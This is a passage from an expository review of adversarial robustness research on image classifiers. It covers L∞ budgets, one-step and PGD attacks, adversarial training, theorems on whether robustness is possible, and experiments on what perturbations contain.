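|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.5 | 1.36 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.0092 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |

The last figure is about one brightness step out of 255. Carlini and Wagner chose L0, L2 and L∞ because most earlier work had used one of them, and said they were not judging which is best. Relying on previous work, they called these norms reasonable approximations of perceptual distance, and they left it to others to construct a better measure.

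### One-step training fails against many steps

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, so it depends on the loss staying roughly linear across the ball. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps instead. Their basic iterative method changes each value by 1/255 at a time, recomputes the gradient, and keeps the example inside the ball at every step by clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

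In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio noted that they limited the size of the perturbation, whereas Szegedy's group had minimised it. They trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples. At ε = 16/255, it classified 73.9% of one-step examples correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network, but 1.5% of examples from an iterative attack with the same budget. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unmodified pictures.

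Kurakin and his co-authors found one reason to distrust such one-step results. When the attack uses the correct label to compute its step, it leaves a simple pattern in the picture that depends on that label, and the network can learn to detect the pattern. Some networks then scored higher on perturbed pictures than on unmodified ones. The researchers called this label leaking. They also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

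### Defence as a min-max problem

A year later, Mądry and colleagues reported that training on iterative examples did work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They wrote the whole task as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the defender could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed attack would succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

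*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) had already proposed training against the worst case in an "uncertainty set" around each example. The user chooses the set to suit the problem. Mądry and colleagues objected that experiments of this kind had used only the one-step attack. They cited a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. This can't be the true robust accuracy, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

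For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows on a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value.
3. Move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
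5. Repeat from step 2, seven times during training and 20 times in the hardest test.

If a value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, it has to stay between 92 and 108. A random start might put it at 103. Three upward steps would take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection would bring the 109 back to 108. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that, apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method. They find the name "projected gradient descent" confusing because optimisation researchers already used it for a more general method.

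For the outer problem, adversarial training runs PGD on the pictures in each batch against the current network, keeps their original labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. With seven attack steps per update, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

Lowering the loss at the perturbed pictures might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes when the network changes. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

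They also had to show that PGD finds perturbations close to the worst possible. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five pictures from each dataset. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were all similar. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

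The results for their larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 were:

| Training | Unmodified pictures | One step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows a more extreme form of Kurakin's finding. The network trained on one-step examples is more accurate on those than on unmodified pictures, but misclassifies every picture under PGD. The network trained on PGD examples loses about eight points of accuracy on unmodified pictures and is 45.8% accurate under the strongest PGD attack in the table. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network was 98.8% accurate on unmodified digits and 89.3% accurate under PGD with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. Very small MNIST networks trained this way predicted the same digit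 for every image.

The min-max problem does not determine S, the set of allowed perturbations, so Mądry and colleagues had to choose it before training. They chose the L∞ ball, citing its use by Goodfellow and colleagues. Training then adapts the network to the chosen set. They found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which cut off pixel values below a threshold. This works well against L∞ perturbations of radius 0.3 on a black-and-white digit, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a threshold between those values undoes the perturbation. Thresholds alone did not explain the network's robustness, since PGD fooled networks into which the researchers had built such features by hand. But thresholds would be much less useful under a different S, such as one that lets the attacker turn a few pixels completely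 white.

### Where the usual budgets came from

Three L∞ budgets became customary: 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues used the first two without giving a reason for either. The closest thing to a justification for 0.3 is the 2014 paper's footnote about ink, which was meant to support 0.25. The same argument would apply equally well to any budget comfortably below 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1, but they had rescaled the images, so that number isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

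Early work on ImageNet used a range of values for ε. In the physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues first compared attacks at values from 2/255 to 128/255. They went no higher than 16/255 in the experiments that followed, because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if at all, and because the attacks already succeeded often at that size. For the 2017 competition run by Google Brain, the organisers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 (out of 255) for each batch of 100 pictures. They then projected every submitted picture into the ball, so nobody could exceed the budget. The lowest of these values, 4/255, became customary on ImageNet, but Kurakin and colleagues don't single it out or argue for it in their report on the competition.

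Later work reused these numbers. *CAAD 2018* (2018), an account of a similar competition, says its limits of 4 to 16 were meant to keep the distortions imperceptible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) uses 16/255 and simply calls it the "competition distortion bound".

All three customary budgets are well above what an undefended network can withstand. They are two to four times the average L∞ changes that Carlini and Wagner needed to produce the easiest wrong label. The budgets are therefore useful for telling defended networks from undefended ones, but this does not show that they describe an attacker or that changes within them leave the correct label the same.

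Fixing ε also affected training. In their ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one ε became robust only to that ε, so they recommended drawing a new value for each image. *PixelDefend* (2017) follows that advice and contrasts it with the practice of Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested at the same value. In Mądry's experiments, the PGD-trained networks did at least as well at smaller budgets, so a fixed ε seems less of a problem there. But the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when ε rose just above 0.3.

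The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge still used the older measure, ranking defences by the average L2 size of the smallest perturbation that broke them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the winning entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% on that score. The organisers had to choose a norm for this score but not an ε.

### Labels for unlabelled points

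In 2018, Goodfellow justified the ball as a practical way to label test inputs, a rationale that has little to do with sensors or with what people can see. An attacker can send any input, so a good test would measure accuracy on arbitrary inputs. But only the pictures in a dataset have known labels, and asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Researchers can instead give all the points in the ball around a dataset picture the same label as that picture. This is the heuristic labeller of 2014, now used for testing as well as training.

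On this view, ε should be as large as possible while the correct label stays the same, since a larger ball covers more of the input space. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the perturbations are supposed to be imperceptible. He would prefer to test models on every possible input if someone could label them all. He favours L∞ for images because it stops the attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels, which could erase part of a digit or draw a new stroke. For malware, he would replace the norm with code changes that preserve what the program does.

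This account of why researchers had chosen their budgets is only partly right. The copied labels and the footnote about readable digits do appear in the 2014 paper. But Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2016 paper that capped ε at 16/255 in its later experiments, partly because people would barely notice the change, and Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity. A budget meant to keep changes invisible should stop where people begin to see them, while one meant to let researchers copy labels should extend until the label becomes doubtful. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST makes sense only for copying labels, since a grey haze over a digit is easy to see but does not stop anyone from reading it.

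Goodfellow called the norm ball a toy game and said that it does not represent a current security problem. He compared it to the fruit fly in biology, a simple subject for basic research. He had hoped that a simple idea, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would win the game and also work on inputs that are hard to label. By June 2018 he described the outcome as disappointing, because the best results had come from training directly on what the test measures.

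## Mathematical results on whether robustness in a ball is possible

In 2018 nobody knew whether the disappointing results came from poor training methods or from a limit that no classifier could beat. Several groups tried to settle the question with theorems. Some proved that adversarial examples must exist if the data distribution has a certain shape, and others proved that a robust classifier must exist if it has a different shape. The theorems are compatible, so the disagreement is about which assumption fits real images.

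### A small error rate on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on.

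Their theorem concerns the inner sphere. Let μ be the share of its points that the classifier gets wrong. However the classifier works, μ limits how far a typical point can be from the nearest error. The argument has five steps:

1. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 500 that is 0.045.
2. When d is large, each coordinate closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Pick any point as the north pole, and almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator.
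3. Of all error regions that take up a share μ of the sphere, a cap around a pole keeps the average point farthest away. This is an isoperimetric theorem, from the family of results about which shapes have the least boundary for their size. Scattered patches of error would be closer to most points.
4. The cap has to start at the height h that a share μ of points exceed. By step 2, h = −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ.
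5. A typical point is near the equator, so it has to move a distance of only about h to reach an error.

For μ = 1% and d = 500, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and √500 is about 22.4, so h is about 0.10. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on the unit sphere lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A typical point therefore has an error within about a fourteenth of that distance, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time.

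Reducing the error rate helps only slowly. With one error in ten million, 100,000 times fewer, the limit rises from 0.10 to just 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points with d = 500. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, yet an attack that moved along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. They also trained networks of three different designs and found that, at each measurable error rate, the nearest errors were about as far away as the theorem allows, so no other arrangement of the same amount of error would have made these networks much more robust.

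The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. A classifier that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any L2 perturbation shorter than 0.15. A small network with squared units learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. When it was trained on only a million examples, more than half of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong, though its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

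Real data also need not behave like a sphere, which is equally wide in every direction. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct an error region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, and they put the distance at about 5.0 for Mądry's network, which had an error rate of 1.4%. Of the two networks, the more robust one made more ordinary errors. A limit as strict as the one for spheres therefore can't hold for MNIST.

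A similar theorem holds for strings of n bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping on the order of √n bits. The proof uses the error-region definition, so a changed answer counts as an error only if it is wrong for the altered string.

### Why random noise misses the errors

Because random changes mostly cancel out, a random step in 3,072 dimensions typically moves only about 1/55 of its length in any one chosen direction. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that the chance that a random step crosses a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with the dimension.

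They checked this on networks that each distinguished between two CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test pictures. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those pictures. When the random perturbations were up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one of them caused an error on only 2.6% of the pictures. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%.

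The second figure is much too high for a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the shortest way across, 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the length would succeed on roughly one picture in 30,000. Either the boundaries of real networks bend towards the pictures, or the attack overestimated the distance to them. In both cases noise is a poor way to look for errors, but the simple model explains only part of the pattern.

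### Do pictures fill the space?

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a model of how pictures arise. A generator takes a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers and turns it into a picture g(z). They assumed that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance. Let r be the distance from a picture to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier

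$$P(r \le \eta) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

Setting η = 2L gives a probability of about 83%. If L = 1 and a typical picture has length √d, a perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of the picture's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000. Unlike the sphere theorem, this result covers classifiers that make no ordinary errors. A classifier has to put a boundary somewhere, and in a high-dimensional normal distribution most points are close to any boundary that leaves a large share of them on each side. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

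They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a generator with d = 100. For any classifier, at least a quarter of the pictures should change label under some perturbation no longer than a tenth of a picture's typical length. An adversarially trained network reached that failure rate at 0.2% of the length, 50 times smaller. The theorem therefore leaves room for much more robust networks and does not explain why existing ones fail under such small perturbations.

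The proof covers any way of sorting pictures into classes, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision withstands small perturbations, then natural pictures can't come from a smooth generator with a very large d. A reader who believes that human vision is this robust can therefore reject the theorem's assumptions for natural pictures.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator. They treated pictures as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and asked how tightly a class clusters. Let U be the class's highest density, where U = 1 means that it is spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Then, for a random picture from the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer within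 an L2 distance of ε is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. But at ε = 1 the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 3,400, and U can easily be far larger. If a class evenly fills a cube with sides half as long, its density in 3,072 dimensions is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. For comparison, two images of random noise are only about 22.6 apart. Photographs are probably far more clustered than the images in this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

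Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to show that high dimension alone does not make a task hard. Replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of values. They proved that this doubles the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. It also doubles the L2 length of the picture, so the perturbation needed stays the same relative to the picture. At 56×56 pixels a digit has 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 picture, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They explain that CIFAR-10 pictures are more varied, which makes U smaller.

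They called the question in their title ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures. More recent work has not solved that problem. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Because the result is about untrained networks, it leaves open what training could achieve.

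### The cost of covering the space around the data

Many researchers suppose that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a thin, curved region of the input space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, asked what this would mean for adversarial training. If the manifold has dimension k and the input space has dimension d, the codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has k = 2 and d = 3, so its codimension is 1.

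An attacker who can move any natural picture by up to ε can reach every point in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Adversarial training trains only on points in the balls around the training pictures, and those balls can cover the entire manifold while missing nearly all of the tube.

About 50 balls of radius ε can cover a flat square sheet with sides 10ε long, whatever the dimension d of the surrounding space. Covering the tube, which contains every point within ε of the sheet, takes at least 48 balls in 3 dimensions and at least 48,900 in 3,072 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the 50 balls that cover the sheet fill at most 0.1% of the tube.

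This is because almost all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is near its outer edge. In 3,072 dimensions, less than a trillionth of that volume lies within 0.99ε of the sheet. A ball centred on the sheet reaches that far out only above points within about 0.14ε of its centre. The number of balls needed also grows exponentially with k, and the manifold of natural pictures surely has more than two dimensions.

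This calculation assumes nothing about how the classifier behaves outside the balls, where a real network might still be right. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that the number of examples needed depends heavily on the learning rule. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, extends each label far off the manifold. For two parallel flat sheets, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbour to guarantee them throughout the tube, or about 1,000 times as many when k = 20. The theorem shows that training on balls can waste examples, but it doesn't establish whether neural networks waste them in this way.

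### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network by about eight points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where no training method can avoid such a loss.

Each label y is +1 or −1. The first feature of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but their average has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time.

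An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount. This moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The first feature hardly changes, since 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1.

Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time. In 5% of cases the first feature contradicts the weak ones, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. When the attacker shifts the weak features of an ordinary input, the result looks just like one of these contradictory cases, and the classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It is then right at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%. In general, if the first feature is right with probability p and the classifier's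 ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both measures. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets don't look like this. They measured the L∞ distance between pictures of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet.

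| Dataset | Closest test and training pictures of different classes | Closest training pictures of different classes | Twice the budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

They set aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures from SVHN and the ImageNet subset. All the distances are more than 2ε. Their values of ε for MNIST and ImageNet are smaller than the customary 0.3 and 4/255, but the distances are also more than twice those customary values.

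If every two classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both robust and accurate. An image that has moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest measured distance between classes is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is over three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods, not the task itself. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap because normal distributions have unlimited tails.

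This reply is weaker than it looks, because an L∞ distance of 0.212 requires only one of the 3,072 values to differ by that much, so almost any two photographs will be separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, whereas their theorem concerns every picture a class could contain. A sample from the Tsipras distribution would pass the same test, since two random inputs almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while 2ε is only 0.12. Yet no classifier for that distribution can be both 99% accurate and robust, so separation between samples can't show whether real pictures come from a distribution that allows both.

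Their training experiments are better evidence. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of the training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. Its ordinary accuracy on the training pictures was nearly 100%. One would expect this gap between training and test robustness if the balls around training pictures cover too little of the space.

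Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. At least part of the observed trade-off therefore comes from the training method. No one yet knows whether any of it would remain under the best possible method.

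### Pairs that no classifier can get right

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a way to calculate a limit on robustness from data. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier gives a single answer there, so it can be robustly right about at most one of them.

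Matching as many such pairs as possible gives a lower bound on the robust error. If 30 of 100 cats each have a different partner among 100 dogs, any classifier must fail on at least 30 of the 200 pictures, or 15%. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, finds the best matching. If the classifier can be any function, no higher lower bound is possible.

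*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) stresses that this limit holds even for a classifier with no ordinary errors, whereas the sphere theorem applies only to classifiers that make some. On the standard image datasets, however, Yang and colleagues report that the limit is zero at typical budgets, because hardly any two pictures of different classes in their table are within 2ε of each other. Like their separation test, a limit calculated from a sample can't account for closer pairs that may exist among pictures nobody has collected.

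### Which results depend on the ball

The concentration theorems depend heavily on the norm. For the cube, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues is the same under L∞ as under L2, but the perturbation limits used with L∞, the norm that Mądry and colleagues made standard, are far smaller. At ε = 8/255 the formula guarantees nothing, even if the pictures are spread evenly over the cube. A better proof would not help much, because if a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5, just 6% of evenly spread pictures are within 8/255 of its boundary.

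Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved, for two concentric spheres, that robustness in one norm can conflict with robustness in another. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary under L2 is 0.15 away from both spheres. By their formula, the best boundary under L∞ comes within an L2 distance of about 0.033 of the inner sphere. They therefore reject the charge that Mądry's network "overfits" to L∞, arguing that it learned the L∞ robustness it was trained for and shouldn't be expected to be equally robust under L2.

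The pairing argument does not require a norm. It works for any set of allowed changes, including rotations of a picture or rewordings of a message, as long as the attacker can turn two inputs with different correct labels into the same input. Allowing more changes can add such pairs but never remove them, so a limit of zero inside a small L∞ ball does not guarantee a limit of zero for a larger set.

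Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who changes the generator's input z instead of the pixels. Such changes could alter the lighting or an object's features, and may move the picture far outside any small norm ball. For this attacker, their theorem needs no smoothness assumption, and its limit is much closer to what they measured. For CIFAR-10, the limit for a quarter of the pictures was 1.6% of the typical length of z, and the adversarially trained network failed at 0.36%. The two figures differ by a factor of about 4, compared with 50 for pixel changes.

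## Experiments on what the perturbations contain

The theorems leave open what an attack adds to a picture. The perturbation may push the picture off the data manifold, the region where natural pictures lie. Ordinary pictures would then never trigger these errors, and only someone who expects an attacker would need to defend against perturbations in the norm ball. Alternatively, the perturbation may contain faint patterns that are in fact correlated with the wrong class. The network would then be relying on details people can't see even when nobody attacks it, and training on perturbed pictures from the ball could be a worthwhile way to change that.

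### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, began by disputing Goodfellow's linear explanation. They argued that a linear model's ordinary output grows with the number of inputs, just as a perturbation's effect does. When they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear SVM looked as strong as before.

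They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learns to ignore the left half. An attacker can cross its decision boundary only by turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which also changes the correct label.

Their own explanation starts from directions in which the data hardly vary. A boundary can lean far over in such a direction and still give almost the same answers on real data, while passing much closer to each data point. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with variance v in the direction the classifier uses and a much smaller variance v_z in another. When the boundary's tilt increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of answers that change is

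$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

With v = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, increasing the angle from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers but cuts the distance from a typical point to the boundary by a factor of about six.

Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting for the worst of this tilt. An SVM with too little regularisation (the penalty that keeps a model simple) tilts its boundary to classify a few awkward training examples correctly. On this view, better regularisation should remove the strongest adversarial examples. But their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so its application to deep networks is a conjecture.

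### Attacks that stay on the manifold

To test whether attacks leave the manifold, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset whose manifold was known. A program generated the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces by known amounts. They trained networks on these images and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 0.3. For each attacked image, they looked for the closest image that the program could produce from the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold.

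Random noise would pass the same test. The program's transformations have only six parameters, while a picture has 784 values, so a random direction has less than a tenth of its length along the manifold. The result shows that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but not that networks are especially weak in those directions.

Their second experiment is more informative. They attacked networks with pictures that stay on the manifold. For datasets without a known manifold, they trained a generative model for each class. Its encoder turns a picture into a short code z, and its decoder, dec, turns a code back into a picture. The attacker changes the code instead of the pixels:

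$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta.$$

Because each decoder has learned only one class, its output should keep the correct label. These attacks were harder to carry out than ordinary ones and made changes a person can describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and his co-authors then varied the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of on-manifold attacks fell as the test error fell, while that of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that an ordinary test set reveals. The link to test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that their generative models reproduced less well.

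More data lowered the test error without making the networks easier to attack, which is evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Stutz and colleagues also argue that the attacker in the task Tsipras's group used to prove such a conflict changes the correct label, violating the assumption that perturbations preserve the label.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation for how boundaries end up so close to the data. The manifold can be pictured as a flat sheet in a room, with cats and guacamoles scattered over it. Shamir et al. argue that the boundary first settles close to the whole sheet, in a "clinging" phase, and then bends slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamoles, in a "dimpling" phase. Shallow dimples are easier to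 learn than a winding vertical wall between the two groups, but they leave every picture a short vertical step from the wrong side.

This would explain why perturbations are small and why they don't look like the target class, since the attack moves the picture off the sheet instead of towards the guacamoles on it. In simulations with two or three input dimensions, the boundary visibly behaved as the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test pictures to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated.

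To test the idea on real pictures, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then measured how much of each L2 perturbation lay along this manifold.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in a picture | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
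| Perturbation's length divided by the length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Distance needed by an attack kept on the manifold, relative to an ordinary attack | 3.6× | 6.2× | 5.7× |

These figures are the main weakness of the case. If networks were especially sensitive off the manifold, the ratio for attacks should exceed the ratio for random directions, but it does so only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST, attacks used on-manifold directions about twice as much as chance would predict. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. They also point out that any ratio above √2 means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but a random direction also easily exceeds √2.

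The last row adds little to the third. If a network is roughly linear over short distances, confining an attack to the manifold lengthens the perturbation by about the ratio in the third row, and the two rows nearly match. The autoencoder's reconstructions are also crude. The average CIFAR-10 picture lay 7.88 from its own reconstruction by one of the paper's figures, about 26 times the length of the perturbations. Another figure implies a distance of about 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbations.

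Later measurements do fit the broader claim that networks give confident answers far from any natural picture. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". They estimated that this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas the set of pictures that people recognise as cats has about 20. Because the network's set for each class has so many dimensions, any dog picture is likely to be close to an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

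### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations carry information about the classes. They defined a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and called it useful if the number is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst perturbation in the ball, and non-robust otherwise. A feature can therefore be robust under one norm or budget but not under another.

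Their best-known experiment trains a network on pictures whose labels look wrong. On CIFAR-10 it goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original training set.
2. Give each training picture a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every cat becomes a deer.
3. Perturb the picture, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it the new label. Spread evenly, this budget changes each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.
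4. Train a second network from scratch on the perturbed pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the second network's training set is full of mislabelled pictures. Yet it learned to classify ordinary ones:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
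| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from visible shapes would call the test cats "deer" and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary pictures. This is evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation, because a network would not learn to recognise cats from another network's quirks.

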